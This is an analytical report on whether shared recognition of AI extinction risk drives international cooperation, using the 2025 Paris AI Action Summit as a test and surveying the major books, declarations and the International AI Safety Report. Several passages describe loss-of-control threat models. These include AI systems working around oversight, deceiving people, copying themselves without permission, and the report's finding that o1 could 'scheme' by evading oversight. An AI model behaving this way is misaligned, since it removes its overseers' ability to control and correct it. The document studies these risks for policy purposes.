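# Does shared recognition of extinction risk make states cooperate on AI? The 2025 Paris AI Action Summit as a test

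## The danger, the books and the summits

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. Within about a decade, the idea spread from a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists to international politics. Between 2014 and 2020, four books explained the danger to general readers, and their authors hoped that understanding it would lead states to cooperate against it. The United Kingdom convened the first in a series of international AI summits in November 2023. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement, and no government accepted a limit on what anyone may build.

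The recognition claim, as this report will call it, is that if the governments of the leading AI powers all accept that the technology could kill everyone, and each knows that the others accept it, they will cooperate to reduce the danger. If the claim is right, the main task for anyone worried about extinction is to persuade leaders that the risk is real. If it is wrong, most of the work will remain even after leaders are persuaded.

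### What the danger is

Extinction risk, the risk that every human dies, is narrower than catastrophic risk, which covers any harm on a very large scale. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe but not extinction, because more than eight billion people would still be alive.

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a state law on the largest AI models, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of research on what could end humanity, cites much higher thresholds. One definition starts at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another at a tenth of the world's population. Even nuclear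 war would probably not cause extinction. By one estimate in the review, which other modellers dispute, a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, but ÓhÉigeartaigh still thinks it unlikely to cause extinction directly. To do that, a disaster would have to reach virtually everyone, in every kind of environment, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

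This gap matters for the recognition claim because a government can imagine coming through a catastrophe in better shape than its rivals, but not extinction. That is why the four authors thought the danger of extinction might unite states that agree on little else.

A nuclear war probably would not cause human extinction, but AI might. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to a global catastrophe: people use it to wage more destructive wars, it speeds up dangerous science such as bioengineering faster than anyone can govern it, or its makers lose control of it. The review links extinction most directly to loss of control, in which developers build a system that plans and strategises better than any human and whose goals differ from the ones they meant to give it. The system works around human oversight that gets in its way. Even without malice, an indifferent system could then destroy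 the conditions people need to live while pursuing some very large project, perhaps one that alters the Earth's environment.

Experts disagree sharply about how seriously to take the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of human extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10% or more. Other prominent researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that works on national security, argued that wiping out the whole species would be harder than people assume, and considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible worries.

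The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Insiders in the AI industry trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios pointed out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that no scientific method produces these odds, and that "doom" means literal extinction to some people while others include the collapse of civilisation. The scholarly term "existential risk" is similarly broad, covering both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A minister who professes concern about existential risk therefore may not accept that AI could kill everyone, and the survey figure above is ambiguous in the same way.

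Worry about loss of control centres on the most capable systems, which governments call frontier AI. The UK government's introduction to the first summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined these as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as reading X-rays. The British definition moves with the technology, so models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are. California law instead sets a fixed threshold, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives as more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) used in training, including any later rounds. Anyone who wants to limit frontier AI has to choose between these approaches or combine them. A fixed threshold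 makes it easier for a company to tell whether a rule applies to it, but it goes out of date as the technology advances.

The British organisers singled out two kinds of frontier risk: misuse by people who mean harm, and loss of control over the systems. Extinction would fit mostly under loss of control, if it fits either. The word "extinction" does not appear in the introduction.

### Declarations and treaties

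When governments agree on something, the kind of document they produce determines whether any of them has a legal duty. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states, whether they call it a convention, a covenant or a protocol. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the main rules on treaties, makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to carry it out in good faith. Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

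A declaration sets out principles and is generally not legally binding. The United Nations, under *Declarations* in its thesaurus, describes such texts as expressing a commitment of will without the binding force of a legal norm. Journalists and officials often speak of states "signing" a declaration, but a government that puts its name to one and then ignores it breaks no legal obligation, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps a loss of trust.

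A binding treaty does not necessarily restrict what its parties may build, though. It might oblige them only to share information, and a treaty that does restrict them still leaves every state outside it free. A binding limit, meaning a legal duty that restricts what a state or its companies may build or release, would bear directly on extinction risk. Each party would still want some way to check that the others are complying, which specialists call verification. Cooperation therefore ranges from talks, through joint declarations, to agreed limits that others can check, and governments can spend years on talks and declarations without ever reaching such limits.

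### Four books

Four authors did much to make the recognition claim widely known. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined what could happen if machines exceeded human intelligence in almost every field, and how hard it might be to control them. *Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a range of good and terrible futures in which people live alongside machines cleverer than themselves. *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that engineers build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so defer to them. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compared natural and man-made threats to humanity's survival and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next century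 at about one in ten.

All four hoped that a danger to everyone would give rival states a reason to restrain themselves together, though none wrote mainly about diplomacy and some were more confident about it than others.

### Four summits

Governments could act on that hope at the summits. Each summit brings together ministers or heads of government, AI companies and researchers, and the host country largely sets the agenda.

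- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, on the safety of frontier AI.
- 21–22 May 2024, Seoul. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* gave its priorities as safety, innovation and inclusivity.
- 10–11 February 2025, Paris. France hosted the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.
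- 16–20 February 2026, New Delhi, with a day added at the end. India hosted the AI Impact Summit under the motto "Welfare for All, Happiness of All", in the English of the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing.

Some of the change from one summit to the next reflects a change of host, because hosts choose the themes, but over time safety has become a less central part of the agenda. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credited the Seoul meeting in *The AI Seoul Summit* with adding innovation and inclusivity to an agenda that had been about safety. Before the Paris meeting, Tech Policy Press observed in *From Safety to Action* that trust in AI, the theme that continued the Bletchley and Seoul discussions, was no longer the central pillar of the event. In New Delhi the organisers gave "Safe and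 Trusted AI" to one of seven working groups, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*, an announcement from the Indian prime minister's office. The meetings also grew. Britain kept Bletchley to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, and Paris drew more than a thousand people from over 100 countries.

### Why Paris is a test

Britain planned the summit series in the order the recognition claim suggests. The first of its five objectives for Bletchley was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action, and the second was a process for international collaboration. At the end of the summit, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) announced that the countries attending had recognised "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". If that consensus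 was real, and if recognising the risk leads states to cooperate, the later summits should have moved up the scale from declarations towards limits.

Paris is a good place to look for that movement. It came fifteen months after Bletchley, which gave governments some time to turn an understanding into a policy. The two countries that dominate the technology both sent senior officials, the United States its vice president and China a vice premier. Each government also had to decide publicly whether to sign a common statement, which left a clearer record than private diplomacy usually does. That record is awkward for the claim, because Britain and the United States had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and neither would sign the Paris statement.

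The Paris summit is still an imperfect test. Nobody called it to negotiate a treaty, and the French foreign ministry openly presented the week as a chance to showcase the AI industry. The claim that recognizing the danger makes states cooperate also has no deadline, so a defender can always reply that fifteen months was too short. One meeting cannot refute a claim about how states tend to behave, but it can count against the confident version, in which states that understand the danger face only minor obstacles to cooperating.

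The claim is that states will cooperate on AI if they share a recognition of the extinction risk, so a summit that produces no cooperation counts against it only if the leaders there recognized that risk. If the leaders in Paris did not believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, their failure to agree on limits was to be expected and does not test the claim.

States also have to recognize the risk of extinction in particular. The governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm, and a state can sincerely hold that view while thinking extinction far-fetched. The recognition must also be shared, meaning that each leading state accepts the risk and knows that the others do. A president who privately fears extinction but thinks a rival's warnings are a ploy to slow the country down has no reason to expect the rival to show restraint. The 2026 talks between the United States and China are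 a useful second case on this point. The two governments discussed the danger far more openly than delegates had in Paris, which makes it harder to blame a lack of agreement on a lack of awareness.

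## How the books expected awareness to lead to cooperation

None of the four authors appears to have thought that states would cooperate simply because their leaders understood the danger. The books can give that impression because they explain the danger at length and contain much less about what governments would do next. When the authors discuss states, they treat awareness as a first step, and several of the obstacles they describe would remain even if every head of government had read all four books.

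### Races among people who know the danger

Bostrom's main worry about rivalry, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, is a race dynamic, in which rivals cut safety effort or speed up because each fears that another will build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on this part of the book, summarises the mechanism. Several projects are close to building superintelligence, and the first to succeed will gain a great deal. Each can improve its chances by spending less on safety, so all do, and the winner builds a more dangerous system than it would have without rivals.

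This can happen even if every team in the race knows that it is adding to the risk. In Bostrom's version, a team's performance depends on its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions. The reading group's convener pointed out that this is incomplete, because a team gains nothing by winning control of a destroyed world. A sensible team would therefore keep some precautions, but fewer than it would like. The convener compared the result to a tragedy of the commons, where each person gains by neglecting something everyone depends on. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman have also developed the idea into a formal model.

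Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, described the same problem in a 2017 talk on AI and international politics. In a survey he had run with colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He remarked that industries rarely put such a number on their own activities. He also quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who wanted to avoid "a harmful race to the finish" and expected that to be even harder among national governments. Dafoe said the race matters so much because it may be fairly easy to make an AI system's goals match human values if its developers have time to test it, and almost impossible if they do not. If so, each developer most needs its rivals to leave it time for testing, and a rival that understands the danger may still not do so.

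*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) closes with what now looks like a small, unintended test of the claim that recognising the risk leads to cooperation. In January 2017, Tegmark's non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, held a conference at Asilomar, California, which Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei attended. The participants discussed a list of principles for AI, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% of them supported. One principle asks teams to cooperate actively so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Another asks that efforts against catastrophic and existential risks be proportionate to their expected impact. Tegmark flew home more optimistic about the future of life than he had been in a long time.

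Hassabis, Musk and Amodei had heard the same warnings in the same place, and each had good reason to think that the others took them seriously, which is close to what shared recognition means. They still went on to lead three companies that compete to build the most capable models. Companies differ from states in that a government could impose one rule on all three firms, whereas nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China. But two governments can sign a treaty, while companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law. Even so, the case is evidence against the view that people who understand the danger will stop racing of their own accord.

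### What awareness was supposed to set in motion

Bostrom thought collaboration could prevent the race. According to the reading group's summary, he expected it to lead developers to put more into safety and share what they learned about it. Progress would slow, leaving time for more considered responses. Rivals would do each other less damage, and people would share the gains more equally. He also thought governments might find sharing easier than they expect. Most people get less from each extra unit of wealth than from the one before, so a fair share of an enormous gain may be worth nearly as much to them as the whole. He added that this might not last, because future wealth could buy things people never tire of, such as extra years of life.

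Bostrom favoured starting cooperation early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most, because parties who cannot tell whether they will be ahead or behind have reason to agree on fair terms. The difficulty, in the reading group's wording, is that the project is "not yet recognized as important". This is the closest his chapter comes to the claim that shared recognition leads to cooperation, since it makes lack of awareness the obstacle to cooperating early.

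But the same argument is a reason not to rely on awareness that comes late. In 2014 few politicians took superintelligence seriously, and nobody could be sure which country would lead. As AI systems improve, politicians begin to take them seriously, but by then they can also see who is ahead, and the leading state knows roughly what it would be giving up. By February 2025 any government could name the countries with the strongest AI companies. On Bostrom's reasoning, a warning that persuades leaders at that stage should bring less cooperation than it would have ten years earlier, and might bring none.

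For the time before governments were ready, Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence only to benefit everyone and to serve ethical ideals that most people hold in common. The Asilomar participants adopted nearly the same sentence and added that the benefit should not go to "one state or organization". More than a thousand AI researchers had signed the Asilomar principles by the time Tegmark's book went to press.

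A government can endorse the principle without slowing down, admitting inspectors or giving up a single project, even while sincerely believing that humanity would be best served if its own side won. On the scale from talks to limits that others can check, the principle belongs with joint declarations. One member of the reading group doubted that it would survive even as a declaration, writing that everyone would support it before superintelligence existed, but that a party that pulled ahead would be unlikely to share.

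Bostrom also considered a joint international project, perhaps one almost completely isolated from the rest of the world. Miles Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, objected in the reading group's notes that such a secretive project makes sense only if the last steps to superintelligence are quick. If progress is slow, there is no single project to join. Brundage also thought that the AI race had already begun, driven by markets as well as governments. He saw a possible way out that does not depend on diplomacy, because firms will invest in safety for their own reasons if customers reward careful companies or if a safer system is also more useful. Awareness of the risk would then influence AI development through buyers and engineers, and heads of government would matter less.

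Russell's account also begins with researchers. *Human Compatible* is mainly about design, but *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), a later essay on the same themes, describes how he expects design to lead to policy. AI researchers must first agree on what a safe system looks like, because otherwise policymakers have nothing concrete to require. If his deferential machines work, states could still have powerful AI and would only have to insist on one way of building it, which is much easier to agree on than a halt. He expects industry to help at first, since one company's disaster would damage all the others.

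On this account, ministers' fear of AI is of little use until engineers have something to offer. Russell also acknowledges opposing forces. He estimates that AI able to give everyone on Earth a respectable rich-country standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today, and he writes that the momentum "appears unstoppable". He is "less sanguine" about enforcement, because someone who wanted to take over the world could remove the safeguards from a system and release it. He has little hope of preventing that, given the world's record against malicious software.

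Tegmark helped to make the danger famous, but he puts less weight on fear than one might expect. He cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who told the Asilomar audience that, according to game theory, much of the world's collaboration rests on positive visions. Brynjolfsson's examples ranged from marriages to the independent states that formed the United States. Tegmark sees little reason for people to give something up unless they can picture a greater gain, so he urges readers to think about the future they want as well as the one they fear. In places he also reverses the claim that recognising the danger leads to cooperation, and argues that good relations come first and make the danger manageable. In a polarised world, he writes, teams racing to build human-level AI will feel more pressure to cut corners than to cooperate, so people should settle international conflicts and build a more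 harmonious society before the technology arrives.

Ord is the bluntest of the four about how badly equipped humanity is, writing in *The Precipice* that it "lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. Better warnings might supply foresight, but he lists coordination separately. According to Shortform, a company that sells book summaries, his diagnosis is that most nations rely on others to prevent catastrophes and carry on with business as usual. Economists call this free riding, and a government can do it even when it is convinced of the danger.

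His remedy is institutions in which all nations take part. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, an essay on what such institutions can and cannot do, uses his idea of existential security, a condition in which the risk to humanity's survival is low and stays low. It argues that much of the answer has to come from international institutions, because the risks cross borders, and that this will be "extremely difficult". It does not predict that cooperation will follow once people are aware of the risks.

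A further difficulty with Ord's case is that leaders may not value future generations as much as he does. Ord opens *The Precipice* by reminding readers that the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for millions of future generations. For him, the loss of all those lives is much of what makes extinction so much worse than other disasters. But governments answer to people who are alive now. A minister could agree with Ord about the probability of extinction and still give it far less weight than he does, perhaps treating it as one more very bad outcome to weigh against losing a war.

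### Self-interest and the killer-robot campaign

Tegmark argues that a powerful state might bind itself because doing so is to its advantage. At a dinner in 2016 he asked Henry Kissinger, a former US national security adviser, about the ban on biological weapons. Kissinger said he had persuaded President Nixon that a ban would be good for American security. The United States was already a superpower because of its conventional and nuclear forces, and it had more to lose than to gain from a germ weapons race with an unpredictable outcome. Russell joined the conversation, and they agreed that the same reasoning applied to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Small rogue states and terrorists would gain most from cheap killer drones, so the great powers should want to ban them.

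The argument from Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a good one, but it does not transfer easily to frontier AI. Nixon could give up the weapons because American power did not depend on them. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may well believe that AI will decide which country is the superpower, and the leading country has no obvious reason to freeze a technology that it expects to keep it ahead. Nixon's decision also shows that a state can accept a limit without believing that the alternative is extinction, which matters for the version of the claim that treats recognition of extinction risk as necessary for cooperation.

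Tegmark acknowledged that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be complicated. Negotiators would have to decide whether to ban development, production or ownership, and whether to exempt defensive systems. They would also have to enforce the ban on components that have civilian uses, and a drone that delivers packages differs little from one that delivers bombs. He still thought a treaty was worth attempting. He noted that many experts consider the bans on chemical and biological weapons valuable despite significant cheating, because the bans stigmatized the weapons.

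The campaign against autonomous weapons tried to turn expert awareness into state action. In July 2015 Tegmark and Russell published an open letter, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed. Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed the results in a podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. By then, Russell said, the vast majority of leading AI researchers had signed, and campaigners had held meetings at the White House and given presentations at the United Nations. Yet the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed a treaty. The diplomats were working by consensus, so a few unwilling countries could block an agreement.

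Russell next considered bypassing the diplomats. He recalled how the photograph of a drowned Syrian boy on a beach had changed European policy on refugees, and he wondered whether pictures of a drone killing a child might do the same for autonomous weapons. In this theory, too, awareness leads to action, but it is the public that becomes aware, and only after the harm. This could not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to respond.

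The episode may be a limited guide to extinction risk. The people who recognised the danger were researchers, not heads of government, and Russell preferred to treat autonomous weapons separately from the risk of AI takeover. A state that builds such weapons also expects to use them against others, whereas extinction would spare nobody.

### The 2025 restatement

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

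In Bostrom's race, a careful or lucky winner ends up with a superintelligence that serves it. An American president who believes this can accept that AI might kill everyone and still conclude that the responsible course is to win, because American engineers will be more careful than Chinese ones. A leader in Beijing can reason the same way about Chinese engineers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rule out such a victory for any builder. If they are right, the state that gets there first dies along with the rest, so it gains nothing by winning and its rivals have no reason to envy it. A government that believed them would have reason to want everyone to stop even if it didn't care about future generations or foreigners.

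This makes the step from belief to restraint much shorter, but it requires leaders to believe much more. They must think that AI is very likely to cause extinction, not just that it could, and that this is so whichever laboratory builds it. Most experts do not go that far. A leader who puts the chance at 10% still sees a prize in nine cases out of ten, and so still has the incentive to race that Bostrom describes.

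People at the institute do not rely on awareness alone either. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief executive, gave an interview to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The episode's questions include whether chip tracking, training thresholds, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China could buy time. Nobody would need to inspect a state that was certain to restrain itself. But a government that fully accepted the thesis could still suspect that its rival did not, and would want to inspect the rival's data centres. Another question is who could be trusted to steer a superintelligence if people learned to control it. A state that expects the control problem to be solved has reason to worry about who would do the steering, and so to keep racing.

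### The argument in four premises

The recognition claim, as these authors and their readers have used it, can be broken into four steps:

1. Leaders of the leading AI states come to accept that advanced AI could kill everyone, and each knows that the others accept it.
2. A state that accepts this prefers restraint by everyone to a race.
3. States that prefer mutual restraint can assure each other that they will keep to it.
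4. States that have this assurance agree on limits, and the limits hold.

The four books of 2014–2020 are mostly attempts to bring about the first step. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the strongest available reason for the second. It is harder to say whether a leader who accepts a smaller risk would prefer restraint. That depends on how large the leader thinks the prize is and how much worse it would be if a rival won it.

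Cooperation can fail because governments lack assurance or because of what they want. Two governments that would both rather stop than race may still carry on, because neither can be confident that the other has stopped. Political scientists call this an assurance problem, and better means of checking can solve it. A government that would secretly carry on even if it were certain that the other had stopped presents a preference problem. Checking might catch it, but the problem lies in what it wants. More warnings about extinction could help with the preference problem, but they would help very little with the assurance problem, because both governments already agree about the danger.

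Limits can also fail after states have agreed on them, even if the leaders who made the agreement took the risk seriously. A new president may not share a predecessor's fears, or a third country may stay outside the agreement. A lone villain could also strip the safeguards from a system, as in Russell's example, and this danger grows if powerful AI becomes cheaper to build.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three steps has an 80% chance of succeeding if the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all three succeed is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If there is only a 20% chance that leaders come to share the recognition of extinction risk, and no other route to limits, the chance of ending up with limits that hold is about 10%. Persuading the leaders would raise it to about 51%, which still leaves roughly even odds of having no lasting limits. If each later step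 had a 50% chance instead, persuading the leaders would lead to lasting limits only one time in eight.

### Three versions of the claim

People who state the recognition claim often leave its strength open, and how much Paris can tell us depends on which version they mean.

In the strongest version, shared recognition of the risk among the leading states is enough to produce limits. If the leaders in Paris shared that recognition, the summit would be expected to produce limits on frontier development, or at least start serious negotiations about them. This version would be hard to defend if there were good evidence that leaders had accepted the risk, known that others accepted it, and still done nothing after a reasonable time. Since Paris produced no limits, defenders of this version must argue that the leaders did not share the recognition or needed more time.

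Either reply may be correct. But the claim that awareness leads to cooperation cannot be tested if its defenders treat the absence of limits as proof that leaders did not understand the risk. Evidence that leaders recognized the risk has to come from elsewhere, such as what governments had signed, published and said about extinction before the Paris summit.

In a second version, states will not limit frontier AI without shared recognition of the risk. This fits the tone of Ord and Bostrom better, since both describe awareness as missing and neither promises that it will be enough. Paris produced no limits, but that cannot count against this version, which predicts no limits if the leaders lacked the recognition and makes no prediction if they had it. A binding limit that governments adopted for some other reason would count against it. They might cap the most capable models because they feared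 that terrorists would use them, and reduce the risk of extinction as a side effect. Kissinger's story suggests that this could happen, because he persuaded Nixon to back a ban on grounds of national advantage. Campaigners would then have a way to get limits without first convincing anyone about extinction.

The most modest version of the claim, which most of the authors would probably accept, is that shared recognition raises the odds of cooperation. It allows for the obstacles they describe and still justifies writing the books. It predicts that governments that recognise the danger more fully will tend to move further from talks towards limits that others can check. Paris is one test of this. The United States–China talks of 2026 are another, although a negotiation between two governments differs from a summit of more than a hundred countries in many ways besides awareness. If cooperation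 stayed flat or fell while recognition grew, that would be evidence against even this version.

Leaders mostly become convinced that AI is dangerous by seeing what it can do, and the same demonstrations convince them that it is valuable. A model that finds weaknesses in a rival's military networks is frightening, but a defence ministry will also want it. Awareness of the danger may therefore come with a stronger reason to race, and it would be hard to separate their effects by simply comparing cases.

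## What governments had acknowledged by February 2025

By the time of the Paris summit, governments had heard scientists warn of extinction risk, signed a declaration about catastrophic harm and commissioned an expert report that mentions extinction. Whether this means leaders recognised the risk depends on what counts as recognition.

### Four grades of recognition

A scientist's warning is the weakest evidence that governments recognized the extinction risk. It shows that the argument was available, and perhaps that officials heard it, but not that any of them believed it.

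An official's private beliefs matter more than public acknowledgments, because a minister who fears extinction may behave differently in office. But historians can rarely establish those beliefs until the archives open, and rival governments cannot respond to fears they don't know about.

Legislators, journalists and other governments can quote a government's public statement back to it, but the statement may be insincere. When many governments write a statement together, they also tend to negotiate until none of them objects, which makes alarming language harder to include.

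The highest grade is common knowledge among rivals, which means that each government accepts the danger, knows that the others accept it, and knows that the others know. The last condition can decide whether anyone holds back. Suppose that an American president and a Chinese leader both privately fear extinction, and that each would stop building more powerful models if the other did. American spies steal a memo that reveals the Chinese leader's fear, and Chinese spies steal one that reveals the president's. Neither side finds out about the other's theft, so the last condition isn't met.

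Each leader now accepts the danger and knows that the other does too. But as far as the president knows, the Chinese leader has no idea that the Americans are afraid. The president concludes that the Chinese leader must expect the United States to race and will therefore race as well, so the president races. The Chinese leader reasons the same way and also races. If the two had announced their fears together, neither could have reasoned like this. Each might still want proof that the other had stopped, but neither would be racing because of a mistake about what the other believed.

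### The scientists' sentence and the leaders who quoted it

The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement opens "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by that day, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The list of notable names in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The only former head of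 state on the list is Kersti Kaljulaid, who was president of Estonia.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule could now see that hundreds of colleagues had signed, and knew that they could see this too. It came close to being common knowledge among AI scientists that many of them took extinction risk seriously, but governments were only the statement's audience.

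The sentence was easy to sign partly because it leaves so much out. It gives no probability, no date and no account of how AI would cause extinction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out that the signatories did not explicitly refer to loss of control, so one may have been thinking of engineered pandemics and another of superintelligence. They also did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, so the heads of three competing companies could sign without changing their plans.

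Two serving leaders read the sentence aloud in the following months. One was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023 as an example of the "very real threats" that accompany AI's benefits. In the same speech, *2023 State of the Union Address*, she called for a global framework and an expert panel on AI like the one on climate change, then offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers (von der Leyen, 2023).

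Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence six weeks later, a few days before he hosted the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told the public not to lose sleep over it and added that some experts think it will never happen. He still argued for action because the consequences would be incredibly serious and the developers themselves were issuing the warning.

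Both leaders reported that experts had said AI might kill everyone, and treated that as a reason for governments to pay attention, but neither made the claim themselves. This is probably as far as a careful politician would go on a disputed scientific question. Either speech would have shown a rival that the speaker took the experts seriously, but not that the speaker was afraid.

Sunak also stated the recognition claim unusually clearly. He said that states did not yet have a shared understanding of the risks, and that without one "we cannot hope to work together to address them". This makes shared understanding necessary for cooperation but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

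### Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed at Sunak's summit, is the only summit text before Paris that both the United States and China signed. Twenty-six other countries and the European Union also signed, and New Zealand followed the next October. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They gave the sources of this harm as deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what their makers wanted. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

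"Catastrophic" is a much weaker word than "extinction", and "issues of control" could cover anything from a trading program that loses a bank's money to a machine that nobody can switch off. One commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased by the number of countries and rated the wording "maybe B+", but noted that it stops short of AI takeover or human extinction.

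Some participants went further than the text. The UK government, summarising the talks as chair, recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. It also recorded a suggestion that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developers had proved it safe. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and some thought the threat to democracy, human rights and equality might also be urgent. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, nonetheless announced that countries "including the US and China" had agreed the first international statement on all these risks.

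Six months later, in Seoul, governments became more specific. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the three texts they agreed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU approved a declaration and an annex on safety science, neither of which mentions catastrophe or loss of control. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement on "severe risks". These included a model helping terrorists or other non-state groups to get chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

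Researchers worry about these abilities when they discuss losing control, and the ministers' list is far more precise than anything in the Bletchley text. The Independent reported that China took part in the summit talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, which was open to it. China's absence from the leaders' declaration is not evidence of its views, because the hosts at both summits had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS noted. The governments' shared description of the danger became more precise between the two summits, but only one of the two leading AI powers endorsed the later version.

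The word "extinction" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or in any of the three Seoul texts.

### A report for governments, written by scientists

The word "extinction" did reach governments, through a report they had asked for. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, a few weeks before Paris. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was the work of 96 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce.

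According to the report, some experts thought that loss of control could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

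Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about whether two conditions will be met. AI systems would need abilities well beyond those they had then, such as planning over long periods and hiding their actions from overseers. They would also have to use those abilities against the people in charge, either because someone told them to or because training had given them goals nobody intended.

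The International AI Safety Report judged that if progress were extremely rapid, nobody could rule out systems capable of escaping control within several years, and that otherwise such systems were unlikely to arrive so soon. There was some early evidence of the relevant abilities. Outside evaluators had found that o1, a new OpenAI model, had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning that it could pursue a goal by evading oversight. There was less evidence about whether AI systems would use such abilities. Researchers had many examples of AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend, but had mostly relied on artificial experiments to study systems that conceal bad goals.

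The report is limited evidence of what governments believed. It recommends no policies and, according to a disclaimer at the front, does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. In a joint foreword, ministers Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain praised the report, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said experts still disagreed about where it was heading. They did not mention loss of control.

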